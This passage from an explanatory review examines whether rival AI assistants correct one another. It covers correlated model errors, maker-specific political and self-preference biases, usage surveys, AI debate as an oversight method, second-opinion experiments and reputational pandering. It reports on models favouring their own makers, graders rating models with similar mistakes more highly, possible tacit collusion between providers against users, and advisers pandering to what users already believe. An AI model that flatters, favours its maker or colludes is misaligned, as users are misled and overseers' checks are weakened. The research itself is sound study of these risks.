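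Zheng and colleagues also ran simulations. In an artificial market, users with such an agent did better than if they had stayed with their original platform. In a market built from Amazon data, record-keeping corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than with their original platform.

Advice is harder to judge than a product. The patient finds out how her back feels after 20 sessions, but not how it would have felt after 12.

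### Providers that respond to one another

The third step of the proof compares a provider's payoff before and after it switches, assuming its rivals don't change what they do. This fits a game in which everyone commits once and at the same time. But AI companies release new models every few months and can react to their rivals. A provider that would gain from being more open if nobody reacted might lose once its rivals do the same.

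Ann and Beth's providers are in this position. With personalized rules, each earns 2 while both stay silent. If provider 1 tells Ann the truth, it earns 3 until the next release. Provider 2 can then retaliate by telling Beth, and from then on both earn 1. Staying silent is worthwhile if each provider values its earnings from the next release at least half as much as its earnings from the current one. So although personalization made them tell the truth in a single round, they can go back to hiding it in repeated play.

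Economists call the general result behind this a folk theorem. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) describes its consequences for firms that repeatedly set prices. If the firms can credibly threaten to punish any firm that deviates, many outcomes can be equilibria, including ones in which they charge monopoly prices at consumers' expense.

Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, prove a version of this result for AI providers. Each provider advises many clients, who play a game against one another. Providers see what other providers' clients do but not who advised them, so when something goes wrong they can't immediately tell whom to punish. In the proof, providers take turns running tests. At rare, random moments, the provider whose turn it is tells all its clients in the same role to take the same action, which visibly shifts what clients do overall. If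 another provider is cheating at the same moment, the combined effect is too large for the tester to have caused alone, which clears the tester of suspicion. Sufficiently patient providers can therefore come close to any feasible outcome that gives each of them a higher payoff than its rivals could limit it to.

These providers want their own clients to do well, so cooperation between them could help users, for instance by getting both sides out of a prisoner's dilemma. The theorem is therefore not evidence that providers would cooperate against the people they advise. But Shaki and colleagues point to earlier studies in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by rewarding and punishing one another, without communicating.

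If providers wanted to collude to withhold information from users, public rules would make that easier. Users need to see the rules to know which assistant to trust, but providers can also read each other's rules and would notice at once if one of them started telling users more.

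## Do today's AI assistants have opposing biases, and do users compare them?

Whether these theories help a real user depends on whether rival assistants have opposing biases and whether people consult more than one. Advisers with opposing biases discipline each other far better than advisers with similar biases.

Researchers can rarely observe what a model's maker wants, so they mostly measure errors in the model's answers. An error may come from the maker's interests or from a gap in what the model learned. Gaps matter too, because a second assistant with the same gaps can't supply what the first missed.

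### How often rival models make the same mistakes

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often pick the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

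Random picking is an undemanding comparison, because a tempting wrong answer attracts people as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compares models with people. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39. For k judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is

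k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the nine models this comes to 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. Kohli's figure for human annotators is 5.8, but the comparison favors people because their majority defines the right answer, so they can't all be wrong. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

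The patient's question has a numerical answer, so she needs to know whether assistants err in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares probability forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster's estimate turns out to be too low. The human figures also come from different questions, so the size of the gap between models and humans is uncertain.

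Correlation is only part of what determines how often two assistants mislead her together. Suppose one accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the other accepts a share p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one assistant accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both accept the same false claim in 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent, and in about 2.9% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the worse assistant also makes every mistake the better one makes.

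Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models that anyone can download, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity as well as its text. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A user who wants a second opinion therefore has more reason to care about how accurate the second model is than about who made it.

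The patient could also ask one assistant to check the other's answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for how accurate those models were. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. But better models make fewer mistakes, so two of them may still be wrong together less often than two weaker ones.

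The overlap in models' errors varies widely by subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that a panel of models almost never settles on the same wrong answer in competition mathematics, but does so on 3% of graduate science questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of problems in one mathematics benchmark. The two results are compatible because models can all be wrong but give different answers, and a user who compares their answers can then at least see that they disagree. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) finds almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models it tested, while the weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90. This runs against the trend Goel and colleagues report, but it is based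 on only 62 tasks.

Many questions have no answer key, and models can still answer them similarly. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what students had misunderstood in 100 math tutoring dialogues and agreed with each other more than with the human consensus. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were. Different models' answers to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

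Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this measure. Even answers that expressed different ideas typically scored about 0.7, and Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers for comparison. The critique does not explain all of the similarity, since very high scores were still two to three times as common among Jiang and colleagues' answers as among answers with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. However, time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and prompting the models differently produced more variety.

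### Biases that differ from maker to maker

Political slant is the best-documented difference between companies' models. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six companies' models write essays, speeches and other texts about 107 policy proposals before the Swedish election of September 2026. Another model scored each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely for it). Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions. OpenAI's model usually wrote balanced texts, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, differed most from the rest. The table shows some of the proposals on which Grok differed.

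| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Permit life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

Grok and the others clearly take opposite sides only on the proposal for a third legal gender. On the last three proposals they lean the same way, and Grok leans further. Part of that shared lean may come from the task, since asking an assistant to write about a proposal encourages it to write in favor. The researchers had also not yet finished checking the scores against human judgments.

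Other audits disagree about Grok. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites studies that find most leading models to be left of center. Some include Grok in that group, while another finds it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) finds that Grok 4.3 goes along with pro-Israel framings more readily than GPT-5.4 mini does, but that both lean substantially toward Ukraine in its war with Russia. A user who consults both models will therefore get contrasting views on some topics but not on others.

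DeepSeek's slant may lie on a different dimension from the American left–right scale. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) cites evidence that one of the Chinese company's models subtly favors authoritarianism and a China-centered view. In principle, Battaglini's construction could exploit this difference by relying on each model on the dimensions where it has no slant. But the user would have to know which dimensions those are, and the audits disagree too much for her to learn this from them.

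Models also favor their own makers. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to match model names with pleasant and unpleasant words. On the companies' public websites, each model favored its own name over a rival's in 87 to 98% of its matches. The preference depended on which model the assistant had been told it was. When the researchers told GPT-4o through its programming interface that it was Gemini, it favored Gemini.

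The same thing happened in a more practical test, in which GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot for a hospital. When told it was ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-based chatbot at 4.77 and a Gemini-based one at 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12. The differences are modest, and rivalry could offset them if each company's assistant favored its own maker. But Gemini 2.0 Flash did not favor its maker in this test. When told it was Gemini, it rated the Gemini-based chatbot at 3.84 and the GPT-based one at 3.90, a difference small enough to be chance. A hospital that asked both companies' assistants would have received one biased opinion and one roughly neutral one.

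### Biases that rivals share

Brand bias is mostly in the same direction across models. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. Only one product carried the name of a real brand. All three models recommended it in all 670 trials, so a shopper who compared their answers would have found that they agreed and seen no sign of bias.

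This bias does shoppers little harm because it works mainly as a tiebreaker. An invented brand won half the time once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher. The models' response to false evidence is more worrying. When Chu and Hou added claims such as a made-up clinical trial to an invented brand's description, it beat the real brand 55% of the time with Claude, 69% with GPT and 99% with Gemini. A clinic could likewise mislead several assistants at once, without paying any of their makers, by publishing false claims where they all look for information.

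The wording of a request can also push every assistant in the same direction. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked six models to write about why a proposal was a bad idea, each model argued against it at least 97% of the time. When asked why it was a good idea, the models argued for it 83 to 93% of the time. Following instructions is not in itself flattery, but someone who asks six assistants why her plan is a good one will probably get six arguments for it. Asking more assistants won't help if all their makers also gain from pleasing her or from the same advertisers.

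### How competition can make assistants alike

Competition doesn't necessarily give users a wider choice. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) study platforms that choose which company's model to offer. Each user goes to the platform whose model suits her best, and users split evenly between tied platforms. A platform's payoff is its share of users multiplied by how well its model serves them.

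In one example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users. Model 1 scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second. Model 2 scores 0.85 with the first and 0.80 with the second. One platform offers model 1 and attracts the first group, and the other offers model 2 and attracts the second. Users get an average score of 0.85, and neither platform would gain by switching models.

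Wei and colleagues then add a third model, after which both platforms offer the new model and the average user gets only 0.84. Scores of 0.91 with the first group and 0.77 with the second would produce this result:

1. The platform offering model 1 switches to model 3, because it would otherwise lose the first group to any rival that did.
2. The other platform now earns 0.40 by serving the second group alone with model 2, since half of all users get 0.80. If it also offers model 3, it gets half of both groups at an average of 0.84, and earns 0.42. It switches too.
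3. Neither platform can gain by going back. Model 1 would attract nobody, and model 2 would again earn only 0.40.

The first group gains 0.01 and the second loses 0.03. Wei and colleagues also show that platforms can all end up offering the same model when one type of user makes up most of the market. Suppose a model's lead among those users is as large as its biggest difference from any other model among the remaining users. Then it is an equilibrium for every platform to offer that model once the main type makes up two-thirds of users.

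In this game, users can tell which model serves them best, and no model has a commercial motive to mislead them. The game therefore explains why the available models may be alike, but it doesn't show whether their makers have similar incentives. It also points to a practical problem with seeking a second opinion, since two services with different names may have licensed the same model.

### How many people ask more than one

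Many people use several assistants. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* reports that, in a February 2026 survey of American adults, 44% use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%, and about half of adults use chatbots at all (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the average chatbot user uses a little over two of them. Many users may still use only one, and the figures count even occasional use.

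Smaller surveys give higher figures. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of 170 respondents used at least two assistants and 53% used at least three. In *LLMartini* (2025), 93% used two or more. But 72% of *LLMartini*'s respondents used language models more than five times a day, whereas Pew finds that only about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) also finds that apps make heavy use of several models, but the people using those apps may never learn which model answered them.

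None of these figures shows how often people put the same question to two assistants, and there is little public data on that. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* describes consumers who switch assistants by task. Someone who plans meals with one assistant and asks another about her back still gets only one assistant's advice on each question. People may also try several assistants because they want to replace their current one. Among 45 Claude users in *Beyond Benchmarks*, those who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude.

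People could stay with one assistant because it was the first they tried or because moving their information is difficult. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that most people encounter conversational AI through one dominant platform and through phone assistants that depend on the operating system's defaults. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a diary study of people who use several AI models, cites earlier research in which people had trouble carrying context from one device to another.

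An assistant's memory probably adds to this trouble. If the patient's usual assistant remembers months of her symptoms, she has to explain them again to a rival. If she leaves something out, the two may disagree because one knows less about her, and she could easily mistake the disagreement for bias. Price matters less when a rival has a free version, but the free version may run a weaker model than the one she pays for. There is little direct evidence on how strongly memory or price discourages people from comparing assistants.

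People do move between AI companies. PYMNTS, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reports that ChatGPT's share of global users first fell below half in March 2026 and was 46.4% at the end of May. AI companies therefore have reason to worry about losing users, but less reason to worry that a rival will contradict a particular answer. In the courtroom example, the judge gained nothing from hearing both lawyers when each expected to be her only source.

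## What do experiments with several advisers find?

The theories assume that someone who consults two advisers knows both advisers' biases and draws every inference their answers allow, and that the advisers expect her to do so. In experiments with students, online volunteers and language models, these assumptions hold only roughly, and a second adviser helps less than the theories predict.

### Students with two biased advisers

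Vespa and Wilson tested Battaglini's result that two biased experts can reveal everything about a question with two parts. Their participants were 249 students at New York University. In each round, a computer randomly picked one of 360 points on each of two circles, which made 129,600 possible answers. Two advisers saw both points and recommended a point on each circle to a receiver, who then made her choice. She earned $20 for matching both of the computer's points exactly, and less the further away she was. The advisers were paid in the same way, but their target points were shifted from the computer's by a bias that everyone could see.

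In the easiest version, each adviser was neutral about one circle and wanted the receiver to be 60 degrees off on the other. The receiver only had to follow each adviser on the circle where it was neutral. In the last five rounds, receivers found the exact answer in 58 of 240 choices. On average they got 77% of the way from a random guess to the exact answer.

In the hardest version, the advisers pulled in opposite directions on one circle and in the same direction on the other, by 45 degrees on both. Full revelation is still an equilibrium, but receivers got only 39% of the way, compared with 56% in an intermediate version. Across these two versions, receivers found the exact answer once in 665 choices.

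The advisers behaved much as the theory predicts, typically exaggerating in the direction of their own bias by roughly the size of that bias. The receivers departed from the theory because they considered each side of the question separately.

The back-pain patient would face the hardest version if an insurer's assistant were biased toward fewer treatment sessions but more exercise classes, while a clinic's assistant were biased toward more of both. Say she needs 20 sessions and 10 classes. The insurer's assistant recommends 16 and 14, and the clinic's recommends 26 and 16. She can work out what she needs if she knows that each assistant shifts its two numbers by the same amount. Both assistants raise the number of classes, and their recommendations differ by two, so the clinic's shift is two larger than the insurer's. They shift the number of sessions in opposite directions, and those recommendations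 differ by ten, so the two shifts add up to ten. The clinic's shift must be six and the insurer's four, which gives her 20 sessions and 10 classes.

When the advisers were biased in opposite directions, most participants averaged their recommendations, giving more weight to the less biased adviser. When both were biased in the same direction, most took the less exaggerated recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount. These rules are sensible for a single number, but they discard the information that makes full revelation possible.

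This explains only part of the loss. Given what the advisers said in the hardest version, a receiver could have got 59% of the way by treating the circles separately and 72% by combining them. Some of the remaining errors came from the unusual setup. In 28% of choices in that version, receivers went the wrong way around a circle, which nobody can do on an ordinary scale. But advisers facing a receiver who takes averages could have earned more by exaggerating further, so the results might get worse with practice.

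Results from the easiest version are more encouraging, because most advisers and receivers had little to gain by changing their behavior. Vespa and Wilson suggest framing decisions so that each adviser is neutral about one of the questions. They cite a parallel experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang, in which advisers revealed less when their messages could point to an impossible state, as Ambrus and Takahashi's theory would suggest.

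### One persuader or two

Vespa and Wilson always used two advisers. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared one adviser with two by having 197 students play a game of Bayesian persuasion. A ball is drawn at random from a box of three red balls and seven blue ones, and the receiver earns money if she guesses its color correctly. The first adviser earns money if she guesses red. He can't see the ball, but he can choose a detector to report its color to her. He can pick an accurate detector, a slanted one that reports every red ball correctly but has a one-in-five chance of reporting a blue ball as red, or no detector. She sees which option he picked.

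A lone adviser should pick the slanted detector. It reports red 44% of the time, and the guesser should believe it, because 68% of the balls it reports as red are red. With an accurate detector, she would guess red only 30% of the time.

Adding a second adviser who wants her to guess blue changes this. He sees the first detector's report before picking his own detector, whose slanted version reports a fifth of the red balls as blue. If the first adviser picks his slanted detector and it reports red, the second can pick his slanted one too. If that one reports blue, the chance that the ball is red drops to 30%, and she should guess blue. With a second adviser, slanting would win the first only 24% of rounds, so he should pick the accurate detector, and she should always guess right.

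In the experiment, receivers guessed right 86% of the time with one adviser and 93% with two, so adding the second adviser halved their errors. This is a gain over the best single adviser, because the adviser who wants a blue guess would have no reason to reveal anything if he were the only one. Seven balls in ten are blue, so the receiver would guess blue anyway.

However, the first advisers did not become much more open. They picked the slanted detector 48% of the time, down from 66%, but the increase in accurate detectors was small enough to be due to chance. Wu and Ye attribute 73% of the extra information to what the second adviser added. That share falls to 50% when they exclude participants who often picked no detector, which was never a good choice for a first adviser.

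First advisers earned about as much by slanting their reports as by being accurate, for two reasons. After a slanted red report, second advisers responded with a slanted report of their own only 56% of the time, and did nothing 14% of the time. Receivers who got two conflicting slanted reports sided with the second adviser in only 77% of cases, though they should always have done so.

Wu and Ye also describe two related experiments with mixed results. In a study by Sheth, advisers could hide evidence but not fake it. Competition led them to reveal more, although receivers drew much the same conclusions from silence as they did without competition. In the published version of Battaglini and colleagues' legislature experiment, several committees did not convey significantly more information than one. Battaglini and colleagues suggest that this was because more advice tended to confuse the decision-maker.

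### Language models that ignore the strategic answer

Students who play advisers slant their advice because it earns them money. Language models that nominally have the same payoffs behave differently. The models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues placed in Crawford and Sobel's game generally reported the state plus their bias. The table shows how much information their messages carried, from 0 (none) to 1 (the exact state). It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which often didn't follow the required format.

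| Bias b | Bias in sessions | Models | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 1.6 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 3.2 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The four reasoning models never used the equilibrium intervals unprompted, though they could often state them when given a hint. Misunderstanding the game does not fully explain this, because in a separate test the models correctly named both the receiver's ideal decision and their own in 41 of 45 cases.

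Vagueness would not have helped a model once the receiver had learned each model's habits. At a bias of 0.12, a model's average loss is 0.0144 if it consistently adds its bias and about 0.05 if it names one of the two equilibrium intervals. Exaggerating more wouldn't have helped either, since the receiver would have learned to subtract more.

It is also unclear how many of the models computed the strategic answer. In another test, the researchers told them to use two more intervals than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the correct intervals in 9 to 35% of its messages, but the other models did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5, which had stated the correct intervals in 65 to 80% of messages when it had the right number of intervals, may only have been filling in a familiar formula.

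This has mixed implications for theories that assume strategic advisers. A user who knows such an assistant's bias doesn't need a second assistant. But if she doesn't know the biases, adding a second assistant of this kind hardly helps, because she learns only how much the two biases differ. If the assistants report 17 and 20 sessions, for example, she could need 16, with biases of one and four, or 13, with biases of four and seven.

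Each model in this experiment was also the receiver's only adviser, so the results don't show whether a model would go along with a rival's exaggeration or object to it. In Krishna and Morgan's theory, the outcome depends on that response.

### AI debaters and human judges

AI safety researchers study a different contest, called debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge decides which is right. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

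*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2024 with mixed results. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges further. Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no such advantage, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering on their own.

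*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that, in both studies, judges were less accurate with a lone adviser than with a debate when the lone adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This is a harsh test of a single adviser, since a real assistant would rarely be wrong that often. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removes this requirement and still reports a benefit from debate, but its judges score a stronger model's answers for use in training rather than seek advice.

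Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran one of the larger tests with human judges, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. All the advisers were GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. Carro and colleagues later ran five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 people in total and copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as advisers. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after the judges heard the advice.

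| Judges | Two advisers debating | One adviser alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: everyone | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Skeptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues: people | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 85.3 → 78.9 | 84.4 → 76.6 |

Debate improved human judgment in both studies, and a lone adviser did not. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate's overall advantage of ten points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference among skeptics could be. The comparison in Carro and colleagues' study is weaker. People who heard a debate started from a lower level and finished nine points ahead of those who heard one adviser, but with some 80 to 90 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that size.

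In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who heard a lone adviser, with no rival, ended up right about 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer, but only 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Among judges who had started out right, only 49% were still right after a lone adviser argued against them.

Debate, at 70%, falls between these two results. It protects the judge from a wrong adviser, but it also adds a skilled advocate for the wrong answer when the first adviser is right. On these figures, the judge does better with a debate only if a lone adviser would argue for the wrong answer more than about 30% of the time. A rival that always takes the other side would therefore do more harm than good for a user whose assistant is usually right.

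Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, on which lower is better and someone who always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After hearing one adviser they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always stated 50% confidence.

### When the wrong side wins

After a debate, human judges still sided with the wrong adviser 30% of the time in Rahman and colleagues' study and 42% of the time in Carro and colleagues'. Pooling judges' votes helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues weighted the votes by confidence, the pooled accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

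Using another AI model as the judge is riskier. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but it lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also put models on panels of three after instructing some of them to hold a false belief about the topic. When the three judges were copies of one model, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. With three different models, the lone correct judge abandoned its answer 19% of the time and the lone incorrect judge corrected its answer 26% of the time. Wrong answers may have been more persuasive on the panels of identical models, or the models may just have followed the instruction to hold a false belief more closely than the instruction to hold a true one.

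Debate experiments normally match the two sides evenly. Carro and colleagues used the same model on both sides and limited each turn to 100 words. Commercial rivals may be much less evenly matched, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that could matter. AI systems and elite competitive debaters tried to change people's minds about British policy questions, with one persuader per conversation. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

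The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. An assistant can write long replies quickly without being right, so one that produces more material might beat a more accurate rival. However, no listener in this study heard both sides, and a rival might have exposed weak claims.

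Debate could also look better in these experiments than it would against a determined seller, because the debaters are reluctant to lie. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on human feedback often refuse to argue for wrong answers. The paper argues that contests of persuasion demand too much of a weak judge, and proposes that advisers work together to narrow their disagreement to a simpler point the judge can check. This would suit advisers who disagree honestly, but it can't help when advisers agree because they share a bias.

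### Second opinions

Most people who consult a second assistant compare the two answers without having the assistants debate each other. Researchers judge the effect of the second answer by how often people follow an AI system's advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) and reject it when it is right (under-reliance).

In Lu, Wang and Yin's *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), online workers had an AI model's help in deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative. Those who also always saw a second opinion over-relied on the model less but under-relied on it more, and their accuracy did not change significantly. It made no difference whether the researchers said the second opinion came from other people or from another AI model.

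This trade-off is hard to avoid. If two assistants each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, and each is right in half of those cases. A user who becomes more doubtful of the first assistant after every disagreement will therefore reject good advice as often as bad.

Agreement between the assistants is more useful, but less so if they share errors. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time if their errors are independent. Their accuracy when they agree falls to 77% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found among nine language models.

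In another of Lu and colleagues' experiments, participants could ask for a second opinion from other people. Those who asked over-relied less on the AI model without under-relying more, but only when the second opinions agreed with the model fairly often. People who choose to ask may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups would be.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time, and answered again. Three advisers led to more accurate answers than one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (about 68% against 64%), but the difference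 on reoffending was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The next table covers people who saw three advisers and whose first answer differed from the majority's. It shows how often they switched when the majority was right, and how often they kept their own right answer when the majority was wrong.

| Task | Switched to right answer: advisers unanimous | Switched to right answer: advisers split | Kept right answer: advisers unanimous | Kept right answer: advisers split |
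|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimous advisers were more persuasive whether they were right or wrong. A single dissenter made people much more likely to stick to a right answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one. With five advisers, people still gained from the advice when the advisers split four to one, but not when they split three to two. Some people said that disagreement confused them.

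Deferring to a unanimous panel made sense here, because Tsuchiya and Baba had picked advisers that made different mistakes. But people also respond to agreement that doesn't indicate accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) splits one AI system's advice into separate recommendations based on different types of input. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not these recommendations agreed. Showing people that the recommendations agreed still reduced how often they overruled wrong advice, from 37.5% to 25%. Showing them a disagreement had almost no effect (46.2% and 46.7%). If people treat rival assistants the same way, two that share a bias could leave a user worse off than one, because their agreement would discourage her from questioning either.

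Checking an AI's answer with another AI may also increase people's trust in that answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged an AI system's answers using supporting information. Those who got this information from a language model trusted the answering system more than those who got the source document as a PDF. Across all participants, people who trusted the system more also accepted more of its answers.

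### What the advisers had to gain

The advisers in these experiments had little in common with a company that sells an assistant. Vespa and Wilson's students earned money by misleading the receiver, but she knew exactly how each of them was biased and learned the true answer after every round. The AI debaters argued for whichever side the researchers assigned them, and the AI advisers in the second-opinion studies had nothing to sell. None of these experiments tested competition between models that companies had trained to earn commissions.

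The advisers also had no customers to keep. Wu and Ye matched their students anonymously with new partners in each round, and each of Carro and colleagues' human judges evaluated a single debate or consultancy. A user who has relied on one assistant for months may trust it more than a newcomer, or may know its habits well enough to discount them. The judges and receivers couldn't choose their advisers or drop one whose answers they disliked, so an adviser had nothing to gain by telling them what they wanted to hear.

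## What happens when advisers compete to be chosen?

Suppose the back-pain patient's assistant earns no commission, and its maker doesn't care how many sessions she books as long as she keeps using it. If she could measure how well each assistant served her, as users can in the selection game of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, the assistant that served her best would win her business. Usually she can't, so she has to judge an assistant by its advice, and her judgment of the advice depends partly on what she already believes.

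### Agreement that looks like competence

When advisers competing to be chosen want only to seem competent, economists call their advice reputational cheap talk. Such advisers usually pander by reporting what the listener already finds plausible, in order to look competent or likeable. Pandering can work even on a listener who wants the truth and reasons correctly.

Suppose the patient thinks there is a 60% chance that she needs treatment and a 40% chance that exercise alone would be enough. Half of all assistants are excellent and always find the right answer. The rest are mediocre and find it 70% of the time, and she can't tell which kind she has. If both kinds report what they find, an excellent assistant recommends treatment 60% of the time and a mediocre one 54% of the time. So she should raise her estimate that her assistant is excellent from 50% to 53% if it recommends treatment, and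 lower it to 47% if it recommends exercise.

When a mediocre assistant's analysis points to exercise, that analysis is right 61% of the time, so reporting it would serve her best. But recommending treatment makes the assistant look better, which is its only objective.

She can work this out too, which limits how far the pandering goes. Once mediocre assistants turn 13% of their exercise findings into recommendations for treatment, they recommend treatment as often as excellent ones do. She then can't infer anything about an assistant's quality from its recommendation, so mediocre assistants gain nothing by pandering further. No assistant has improved its reputation, and the mediocre ones are now right slightly less than 69% of the time. The damage grows with the strength of her initial belief. If she had been two-thirds sure at the start that she needed treatment, mediocre assistants would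 turn 23% of their exercise findings into treatment recommendations.

The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen analyzed this problem in general form in 2006. According to Hörner and Onuchic's summary in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), the incentive to pander generally rules out an equilibrium in which the adviser tells the truth when its payoff is the listener's opinion of its expertise. Hörner and Onuchic also cite models in which advisers lean away from the listener's beliefs, rather than toward them, for the sake of their reputations.

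### How feedback and rivals reduce pandering

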